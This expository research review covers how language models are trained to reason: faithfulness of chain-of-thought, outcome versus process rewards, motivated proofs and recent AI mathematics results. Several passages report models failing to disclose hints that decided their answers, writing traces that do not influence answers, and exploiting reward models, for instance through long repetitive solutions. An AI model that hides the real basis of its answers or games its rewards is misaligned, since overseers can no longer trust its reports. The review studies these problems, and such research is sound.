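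In the most informative experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only during testing. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate without hints as the model trained the ordinary way, and wrong hints misled both about equally often. But as training went on, the ordinary model acknowledged the hints less often, while the CoT Gradient model's rate held steady. Training had neither included hints nor rewarded the model for mentioning them, so this measure was independent of the training target.

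The same can't be said of their other main measure, which compares how sensitive the answer is to the problem and to the trace:

direct reliance = Σ g over problem tokens / Σ g over all tokens

where g is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss at each token. It fell with CoT Gradient, but the methods interfere with these same connections, so some improvement was likely even if the reasoning had changed little.

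Another option is to reward faithfulness directly, as in counterfactual simulation training, which Hase and Potts introduced in 2026. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the method rewards a trace when it helps a second model predict how the first would respond to a changed problem. If a trace includes "I trusted the professor", the second model can predict that the answer will change with the professor's guess. Because the reward is itself a test of faithfulness, it would take a different test to confirm that a higher reward reflects more faithful reasoning. The method also requires a second model throughout training, unlike restricting the flow of information.

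### Giving shortcut examples less weight

A developer might instead try to reduce what the model learns from examples that encourage shortcuts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for two signs of such an example. The parameter change it calls for does little to help on a separate validation set, and most of that change comes from the answer rather than the steps. They combine these signs into a score S and multiply the example's influence on training by

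w = e^(−3S)

An example with a score of 0.5 counts about 22% as much as one with a score of 0. A second procedure changes the direction of the remaining updates.

In one task, a network has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5, which fails for 7 + 1. The shortcut determined 70% of the training examples, apparently including their labels. Across three tasks of this kind, the method raised overall accuracy from 68.8% to 92.5%. On problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, which directly test the intended improvement, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 87.9%.

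However, these results are about brittle success, not whether a trace determines an answer. The network had only 3.2 million parameters, and the tasks were yes-or-no classifications. The formula for the second procedure also seems to work partly against its purpose. It removes whatever part of an update lies along the direction that helps on the validation set. That makes sense when an update points the opposite way, but the procedure also removes the helpful part of updates that help slightly.

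The method also depends on 500 validation examples that all follow the true rule, in addition to 2,000 training examples. A developer who had those validation examples could simply add them to the training data, but none of the eleven methods Cao and colleagues compared it with does that.

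## Does rewarding correct answers differ from imitating them?

Imitation training and reinforcement learning can start from the same list of problems and answers. Imitation training makes the listed answers more probable. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model first writes its own attempt at each problem. If its answer matches the listed one, training makes the whole attempt more probable, including the steps.

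### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose a model tries 12 × 34 four times.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × 4 = 38, 12 × 30 = 370 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 350 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| Works the columns but never carries | 308 | 0 | −1 |

The last column follows a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

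advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then changes the parameters in the direction

Σ advantage × gradient of log p(attempt | problem)

Rewarding correct answers makes the first attempt more probable, including the steps 48 and 360, which nobody supplied. It also makes the second attempt more probable, even though that attempt reaches the correct answer only because two mistakes cancel. A process reward, which scores each step, would distinguish between these two attempts and would also give the third attempt credit for 48.

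Over many problems, checking only the final answers can still favor correct steps to some extent. Mistakes that cancel for 12 × 34 will seldom cancel for 57 × 68, so a model that multiplies correctly will earn more reward. This is the main reason to expect that rewarding correct answers would teach steps that imitating the same answers would not.

The method has some weaknesses. If the model can reach the answer without its written steps, the reward hardly depends on what those steps are. If all four attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing, whereas imitation would still push it towards 408. Rare successes also get more weight, even when they are lucky. If only one of the four attempts were right, its advantage would be about 1.73.

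### Early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school math problems from GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome-based training, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on its own successful solutions, as in STaR, with 96 attempts at each problem. They trained another copy to imitate solutions written by people, but they didn't train any model to imitate answers alone.

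The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems a model got wrong, and trace error is the share of its right answers that came with at least one wrong step, as judged by people. In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions.

| Training | How one solution was selected | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
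| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome reward | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome reward | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Without training, the model had a final-answer error of 41.5%. Rewarding answers therefore improved accuracy almost as much as imitating full solutions, but it produced more wrong steps in solutions with right answers. The size of that difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Based only on mistakes that both raters saw, trace error with majority voting was 7.9% after outcome reward and 4.8% after imitation.

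Surprisingly, the scores of the reward model trained on answers agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with whether the final answer was right. Perhaps a model can learn to recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. However, they used the reward model only to pick the best of another model's solutions, and then checked the chosen solution's final answer. They did not use the reward to train the model that generated the solutions.

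People labelled 800,000 solution steps for this study. The reward model trained on these labels scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right, so one doubtful step could give a long solution a low score. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions it chose were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

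The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both. The model trained on step labels still performed better, partly because an answer key marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through wrong steps.

### Long traces without demonstrations

DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed how far a model could get with outcome rewards and no reasoning traces to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes starting with a base model and rewarding it for correct answers and for marking its reasoning separately from its answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because models tend to exploit them in long training runs.

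R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, or about 5 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The reward wasn't based on length or checking, so these habits presumably became more common because attempts that had them were right more often.

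When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training, response length and accuracy jumped. This suggests that the model was using the extra text, but doesn't establish that the text accurately described how the model reached its answers.

R1-Zero is weaker evidence that answers alone can create reasoning from nothing. The base model had already been trained on a vast amount of text and could solve some AIME problems, so there were correct answers to reward from the start. The networks that failed to learn parity from answers began without comparable training or ability.

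R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained R1 to imitate thousands of more readable traces, and later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example to illustrate one of six ways a small model trained with outcome reward reached right answers by unsound reasoning. The model also generalised from a few cases, made assumptions that happened to be true, and divided by quantities without checking that they weren't zero.

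Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle step" for a right answer that appears abruptly after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. To find out where such answers come from, they had the model answer immediately and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound reasoning. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers. It could also have been making good estimates, but in either case it could reach the answer without relying on the trace.

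Stronger models made similar mistakes. The researchers selected 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 right answers to these problems rested on flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, since the researchers chose these for being easy to get right for the wrong reasons.

Outcome reward may still make correct answers with flawed reasoning less common. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had Claude check Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers and found flawed reasoning in 26% of them. After training with outcome reward, the figure was 8%. The two figures come from different sets of problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

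### Do the steps improve during training?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, explain why they might. Let p be the share of a model's traces that are sound, α the chance that a sound trace leads to the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. With many attempts at each problem, the average advantages under GRPO are

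sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed traces: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound traces average about +1.0 and flawed ones about −0.4. A flawed trace that gets lucky still receives +1.2, but four out of five flawed traces fail, and training makes those less probable.

All of this assumes a gap between α and β. If flawed traces lead to the right answer as often as sound ones, both averages are zero. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, in which case training could reinforce bad reasoning.

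To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with rewards based on its final answers and had another model check its reasoning. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. Even when the model was getting nearly all the easier training questions right, many of its solutions still contained flaws.

They also used this check to reconsider an argument that outcome reward teaches nothing new. When researchers allow a base model hundreds of attempts at each problem, it often solves as many as the trained model does. This suggests that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. However, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one with probability

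1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if it had sound reasoning as well as the right answer, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. They found little or no advantage on three other tests, perhaps because the base model could already solve many of the problems on two of them and the third contained a lot of physics. Outcome reward can therefore improve reasoning on some tests, beyond making the model produce answers it could already reach more often.

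### When the trace stops mattering

A sound reasoning trace may still have no effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem. They measured how much the model used its trace and how much the trace revealed.

Their measure of causal importance is a version of the truncation test. It cuts the trace after each token and compares the probability of the model's answer at that point with its probability after the full trace:

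causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after all T tokens, and JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A score near zero means the model's answer was already fixed before it began to write. In the sufficiency test, a second model tries to find the answer from the trace, once with the question and once without it. The trace passes if the two answers match.

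Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. For example, accuracy improved on a task that involved rotating, mirroring and cropping grids of numbers, while the traces shrank to vague plans without the intermediate grids.

One explanation is that the model didn't need to reason on these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, it did about as well without a trace as with one. On the others, it scored about 18 points higher when trained with traces. We would expect this pattern if outcome reward strengthens the use of a trace only where the trace helps to earn the reward.

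A further experiment complicates this explanation. On eight tasks with low scores, the researchers first trained the model to imitate up to 512 reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. Accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without the traces, and causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4. So reasoning could help on these tasks, but training on outcome reward alone hadn't produced reasoning that did. A little process data gave reinforcement learning better reasoning to reinforce, and 64 traces raised causal importance about as much as 512.

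### Do models disclose hints after reinforcement?

Outcome reward also gives a model no incentive to disclose a planted hint, because a correct answer receives the same reward whether or not the model mentions the hint that led to it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether rewarding correct answers makes models more likely to acknowledge the hints they use. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that it did at first, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward didn't become more likely to say so. According to Young, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

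Those models were trained with hints that helped them earn reward, but Jia, Benton and Easley saw disclosure decline under ordinary outcome reward even when training contained no hints. A model can improve its steps on ordinary problems and still fail to mention a hint that decides its answer on others, so neither result means that the mathematics in the traces was wrong.

### When are answers enough?

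In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues studied when outcome reward produces step-by-step reasoning. A model is given two chains of arrows in scrambled order and a starting point on one of them, and must name the point at the end of that chain. It can write any number of intermediate points first, but the reward depends only on the final one.

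Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably answer in one step when the chain is long. But a single-layer transformer can succeed by writing down each point in turn. The researchers proved that a model trained with outcome reward learns this method if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. The model then also succeeds on longer problems. If every problem starts far from the end, learning takes exponentially long.

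A simplified case shows why. Suppose the model slips onto the other chain with probability 0.2 at each step. Its chance of finishing on the right chain after n steps is

(1 + 0.6ⁿ) / 2

Reducing the slip rate to 0.19 raises the model's success rate by one percentage point on a one-step problem but by less than 0.002 points on a 20-step problem, so the reward barely changes on the longer one. Supplying part of the solution also reduces the number of steps the model must complete before it is rewarded.

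Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on systems of equations. Training only on problems of the hardest level, 15, gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it contained no problems as hard as the test problems. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work.

The proof assumes the model starts out slightly biased towards following the arrows forwards, so it explains how outcome reward strengthens a weak ability, as it did for R1-Zero, but not how the ability first appears.

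Other theorems ask how many examples a learner needs if computing time is no object. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that a learner can estimate the value of individual steps from total rewards, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the error in predicting a model's total reward is at most proportional to

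H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of scored attempts, and C a measure of how poorly those attempts cover the steps that the model takes. With C fixed, doubling the number of steps requires at most eight times as many attempts. If the attempts never include a step that the model needs, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a case where a checker needs more examples to learn from final answers than from step labels. It considers a set of solvers that each have one weak step, in different places, but succeed equally often, so the final answers don't show which step is weak. Training the checker with step labels requires about n / ln n times fewer examples for an n-step solution, which is 6.7 times fewer for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's result allows for a gap of this size.

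These results concern how efficiently a learner can use rewards. They don't guarantee sound reasoning steps if lucky answers also earn the reward.

### Rewarding the steps

Process rewards address that problem, but they require scoring each step. Simply adding those scores to the outcome reward can lower accuracy. When Ye and colleagues did this with an existing reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score. Its accuracy across five mathematics tests was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for outcome reward alone.

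Using the scores only to choose which attempts to train on gave better results. This method, PROF, discards right answers with low step scores and keeps a balance between right and wrong attempts. It raised accuracy to 51.7% and reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 8% to 6%. The filter is far from precise. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would have removed.

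*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that step scores can favour fluent solutions that end in the wrong answer, so its method compares scores only among attempts with the same outcome.

A more specific grader can reduce miracle steps. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a smaller model to score whole solutions against it. Such a grader could in principle also score proofs, which have no short answer to check. With the grader's scores as the reward, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote out more of its working. Gemini also judged the final solutions and might have favoured a model trained on its marking schemes, but the researchers found no such bias when they compared its judgements with people's.

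*GRACE* (2026) tested rewards for reasoning steps on questions about supplied texts. It counts a step as faithful if the text supports it, whether or not the step determined the answer. Rewarding only correct answers made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurate but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a step reward raised that score to 74.6.

The table compares each process reward with outcome reward alone.

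| Method and model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, with process reward | Soundness or support, outcome only | Soundness or support, with process reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROF, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 92 | 94 |
| Marking schemes, Qwen3-4B | 57.9 | 83.9 | 26.7 | 62.6 |
| GRACE, Qwen3-4B | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| GRACE, Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

The rows can't be compared with one another because they use different measures. For PROF, soundness is the share of correct answers without a detected flaw. For marking schemes, accuracy is the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, and soundness counts only solutions that also have valid reasoning, so the large gain in that row doesn't mean a typical attempt improved as much. For GRACE, accuracy measures how much the answers overlap with the correct ones on one of two sets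 of questions.

*FaithRL* (2026) also rewards reasoning steps that are supported by evidence. The share of such steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while other methods, including outcome reward, produced no comparable increase. Some increase was likely because the training rewarded this property. More generally, rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative.

Supported or valid steps may still have no influence on the answer, so Yu and colleagues tried rewarding influence directly. They added either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, but sufficiency still improved when the researchers removed such repetition. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded, the extra rewards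 didn't reliably raise accuracy, because they contained no information about how to solve the problem.

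## Do published proofs teach a model to find proofs?

A published proof must contain everything a reader needs to check a result, but it doesn't have to explain how anyone thought of it. Journals accept proofs for being correct, and page limits encourage authors to cut whatever isn't needed for correctness. Mathematics is therefore the clearest real example of finished expert work.

### Rabbits out of hats

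In 1949 the mathematician George Pólya discussed how a proof can be correct and still fail to satisfy the reader. He suggested that readers want to see that each step is right and how it advances the argument, as Morris recounts in *Motivated Proofs*. Morris adds that they also want to see where the step came from, which a motivated proof shows them. An unmotivated proof contains what mathematicians call rabbits out of hats, steps that appear from nowhere and turn out to do exactly what the proof needs.

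Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, leads a group trying to make this idea precise. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022), he describes the aim as a finite list of types of move that can generate every proof people would call motivated.

*Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, including Gowers, 2024) compares two proofs of Cantor's theorem. According to the theorem, matching each member of a set X with a subset of X always leaves out at least one subset. For example, if X is {1, 2, 3}, we could match 1 with {1, 2}, 2 with {3}, and 3 with the empty set. We write f(x) for the subset matched with x.

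The usual proof begins by naming D, the set of all x that are not in f(x). In the example, D is {2, 3}, which we left out. It is easy to check that D is always left out, because any y belongs to exactly one of D and f(y), so the two can't be the same set. But the reader has no idea why anyone would have tried D.

The motivated proof has to find D:

1. We want a subset that differs from f(y) for every y. Call it {x : P(x)}, the set of all x with some property P, and leave P undecided.
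2. Two sets differ if some element belongs to only one of them. There are few elements to try, and y is the obvious one.
3. If y is in f(y), then P(y) has to be false. If y is not in f(y), then P(y) has to be true.
4. So P(y) must be "y is not in f(y)", which gives D.

Both proofs use the same set to prove the theorem, but a reader learns a method to try on another problem only from the second.

### The wrong kind of data?

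In a September 2025 post, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers argued that the wrong kind of data held AI back in mathematics more than a shortage of data did. When a problem was too hard for a language model, the model often imitated the style of a paper. It presented an object without explaining how it was found, then argued that the object had the required properties. The argument was wrong but looked much like a correct one, so a model that learns from the surface of the text can't easily tell the two apart.

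Papers also leave out the failed guesses and how their authors worked out what was wrong with each one. Mathematicians therefore seem to guess an object and check it, and Gowers thought models had learned to work this way. As in the game with two boxes, the author who writes "let D be the set" has knowledge that the model imitating those words lacks.

Guessing works well when a standard construction is readily available. Gowers therefore expected current approaches to plateau, with models becoming good at problems a suitable expert would find fairly straightforward but not becoming good at research.

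Frieder and colleagues had made a similar case. They also speculated that a model that can write motivated proofs would do better on new problems, because it would be less likely to repeat its training data blindly and would rely less on brute-force search. In a small trial, they explained the idea in prompts to two models of the time, o1-preview and Llama 3.2, and requested motivated proofs of five elementary results. The models usually included some comment on the key object, but their explanations often had no substance. In o1-preview's proof of Cantor's theorem, "an important question arises", namely whether x belongs to its own subset, but that question is the step that needed motivating. Llama's proof stated both that x belongs to its subset and that it doesn't, but still arrived at the right set.

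The models also judged whether proofs were motivated. When shown proofs that a model had tried and failed to motivate, o1-preview rejected them in 13 of 15 trials and Llama in only 3. Frieder and colleagues suspect that length and a chatty tone misled Llama. There were only three trials on each of five proofs, so the exact scores mean little, but the errors suggest that a model can copy the style of an explanation as easily as the style of a paper, which is a problem for anyone who wants to collect process data.

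### Building the database

Gowers's group is now trying to produce the missing data, with money from the AI for Math Fund. Gowers decided against simply asking mathematicians how they found their proofs, because people can forget within seconds where an idea came from, and they disagree about what is obvious.

Contributors will instead enter what Gowers calls structured motivated proofs through a website that doesn't let them type any mathematics. They can select expressions already on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject "obvious" suggestions. Someone entering a proof of Cantor's theorem couldn't type the definition of D, so they would have to leave the subset undecided and generate P from the conditions it must meet.

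Contributors can also bring in known theorems if these are obvious in context. As a rule of thumb, a theorem is obvious if it is among ChatGPT's first suggestions for a prompt that doesn't hint at it. When Gowers asked how to show that a function takes the value 1 somewhere, ChatGPT's second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, the standard tool. This test will become more lenient as models improve, because a model with good recall of the literature may immediately suggest something that no student would think of. Gowers anticipates such cases and plans to have human moderators check the entries.

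Most contributors will already know the proof they are entering, so the database will contain reconstructions rather than records of discovery. A language model told to hide an answer it could see still relied on it almost as much. The website should work better than that instruction because it restricts what contributors can do, but knowing how a proof ends still helps a person pick the right item from a menu. The entries may therefore contain fewer wrong turns than a real search.

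The group hoped to have the website ready by the end of 2025 and about 1,000 entries by autumn 2027. By March 2026, when Gowers gave the talk *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, the group had a working prototype that still lacked many features. The funder's project page, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs*, also describes a parallel version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Until the database exists, nobody can test directly whether training on it helps.

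### From answers to proofs

In early 2025 the evidence seemed to favour Gowers's view. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade models' full solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders can notice missing steps that checking only the final answer wouldn't reveal. Models that did well in competitions with numerical answers mostly earned less than 5% of the marks, and the best earned about a quarter.

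That July, models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Vatter, a mathematics professor, points out in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that both failed on the hardest problem, as almost every student did, and tied with 46 students for 27th place. Vatter also found that models able to solve very hard problems still often got basic logic wrong.

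Developers had meanwhile begun training models to check proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward another for writing them. The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for acknowledging a flaw than for wrongly declaring the proof correct. Google's Aletheia system also has a "verifier" module to check proofs. But according to *Nature*, language models still miss many errors in mathematical text and report some that don't exist.

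Lean is a much safer check. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes having two language models write an exposition of a theory from classic papers. A company translating the exposition into Lean found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims in it.

### The results of 2026

In May 2026, Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced PhD-level research in under two hours, with no mathematical help from him. The problem concerns the totals from adding a fixed number of members of a set of whole numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out how many different totals a large set can have, and had built sets that achieve every possible count. But some of the numbers in his sets grew exponentially with the size of the set. ChatGPT found sets whose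 numbers grow only polynomially.

Some of Rajagopal's sets used powers such as 1, 4, 16 and 64. Each is four times the one before, so certain sums coincide, but few others do. ChatGPT started with smaller numbers u₁, u₂, … whose sums hardly ever coincide, then included 4u₁, 4u₂ and so on in the set. This keeps about half of the useful coincidences without the exponential growth. Rajagopal called the idea original and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. He could explain the motivation for it only in retrospect. The rest of ChatGPT's proof closely followed his own.

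So the model had produced an idea that seemed to come from nowhere, but it worked. ChatGPT had also improved an older construction by replacing one of its building blocks with a more efficient one. That replacement becomes obvious once someone describes the older proof differently, but Gowers found it very hard to say whether the model had described it that way.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including a new lower bound on Ramsey numbers. If every two of n points are joined by a line in one of k colours, and n is large enough, some of the lines must form a triangle of a single colour. The Ramsey number is the smallest n for which this always happens. To prove that the number is large, it is enough to find a colouring of many points with no such triangle.

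A few days later, Gowers noticed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all of the most famous results by language models were likewise examples, or counterexamples to something mathematicians had believed. The models' best proofs of general theorems were not at the same level.

Gowers doubted that logical form was the reason. Vinogradov's theorem states that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov showed that an N with a certain property exists, but nobody would call the result an example, because all the difficulty is in proving the claim for every odd number beyond N. Proofs of general statements also involve finding things, such as a lemma that splits the problem in two.

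Gowers thinks the method of search is what matters. A model can try standard examples one after another, build an object piece by piece, or pick one at random and show that it probably works. These methods suit a system with wide knowledge and great speed. Other methods require a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". One is to diagnose why a guess failed and adjust it. Another is to leave the object undecided and collect the properties it needs, which is how one finds D in the motivated proof of Cantor's theorem.

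A good sense of which steps to try greatly reduces the search for a proof. As a rough calculation, if a proof takes 20 steps and there are ten plausible options at each, there are 10²⁰ paths to search. Someone who can rule out seven of the ten options at each step has about 3.5 billion paths left.

Gowers didn't see how models would learn from tidied-up proofs which approaches are promising. He acknowledged that people learn this by doing their own research, not by reading about other people's. That weakens the case for the database, because reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from its own attempts. He suggested penalising models for exploring too many dead ends, which would encourage pruning.

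The next major result fitted his description. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether their solutions can break down, or "blow up". Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* explains that one blowup is enough to settle it. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents found one in 88 hours, Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. That is about a century of combined agent time. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean.

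The agents built on some earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that the nontrivial zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Because there are infinitely many of these zeros, checking them one by one could have disproved the hypothesis but never proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

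The pattern Gowers saw in August therefore no longer holds for the most famous result. He had expected models to keep improving quickly, so this doesn't count much against him. But his forecast that they would plateau below research level has failed, even though he thought much of his argument also applied to systems trained with reinforcement learning.

### Which ingredient did the work?

The forecast could fail even if Gowers was right about the data. His complaint was that a model can't easily tell a wrong rabbit from a right one. A Lean checker can, so a system that uses one can make many wrong guesses and discard them. The models behind these results were trained by reinforcement learning as well as on published mathematics, and their developers could run enormous searches and check the output. In some cases, mathematicians were closely involved. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS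 statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and models working together.

These successes are strong evidence that a system can find research-level proofs without a public database of motivated proofs. They give little reason to think that imitating finished proofs would have been enough, because nobody has reported how the same models perform without the other ingredients. The companies may also have trained the models on reasoning that mathematicians wrote specifically for training.

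We can't tell from published proofs alone whether they teach a model to find proofs. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The code doesn't show which ideas failed, or whether the successful one came from insight, a long search or a forgotten paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the Riemann proof unreadable to humans.

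This also makes it hard to apply the test that Gowers proposed in August. He would be confident that models had a nose if one found a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used polynomials in a way he had never considered and prompted a lot of new work by other mathematicians. Someone has to understand a proof's method to judge that, and mathematicians may not hurry to do so. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, describes colleagues debating whether to decipher a large batch of papers and Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October, or move on. If later models train on such proofs, they will be learning from finished work that shows even less of the reasoning than an ordinary paper does.

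Gowers suggests studying weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the literature, to see which kinds of problem they can solve. One could also train two copies of such a model on the same theorems, one with the published proofs and the other with motivated versions. The number of attempts each copy needs on new problems would be more informative than whether it eventually succeeds, since a model that is poor at choosing what to try can still find a proof if it searches enough.

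## Do models benefit when help is gradually withdrawn?

Besides training a model to imitate a finished solution, a developer can show it the first part, have it write the rest, and reward it if the answer is right. As the model improves, the developer shows less of the solution, much as a teacher gradually removes steps from a worked example. *AutoScaffold* (2026) uses the term "training-time scaffolding" for the broader practice of adding a strategy, hint or partial solution to the prompt during training.

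Researchers used a different kind of fading to train the small network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers. They removed steps from the text it learned to write, until it wrote only the answer. In scaffolding, developers instead remove steps from the prompt, and the model has to supply them.

### Starting near the end

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start the model near the end of a correct solution and then move the starting point back towards the problem. The reward depends only on the final answer throughout. A four-step solution of 12 × 34 shows why this helps:

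1. Split 34 into 30 and 4.
2. 12 × 30 = 360.
3. 12 × 4 = 48.
4. 360 + 48 = 408.

Suppose a weak model gets each of four steps right with probability 0.3, and any wrong step leads to a wrong answer. Without help, it succeeds with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about once in 123 attempts. Eight attempts will usually all fail and earn the same reward, so a training method that compares attempts gets no signal from them. But if the prompt contains the first three steps, the model only has to add 360 and 48. Once it can do that 90% of the time, the developer removes step 3 from the prompt, and so on.

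| Prompt contains | Chance of success at the start of the stage | Chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 92% |
| Step 1 | 0.3 × 0.9² ≈ 0.24 | 89% |
| Only the problem | 0.3 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.22 | 86% |
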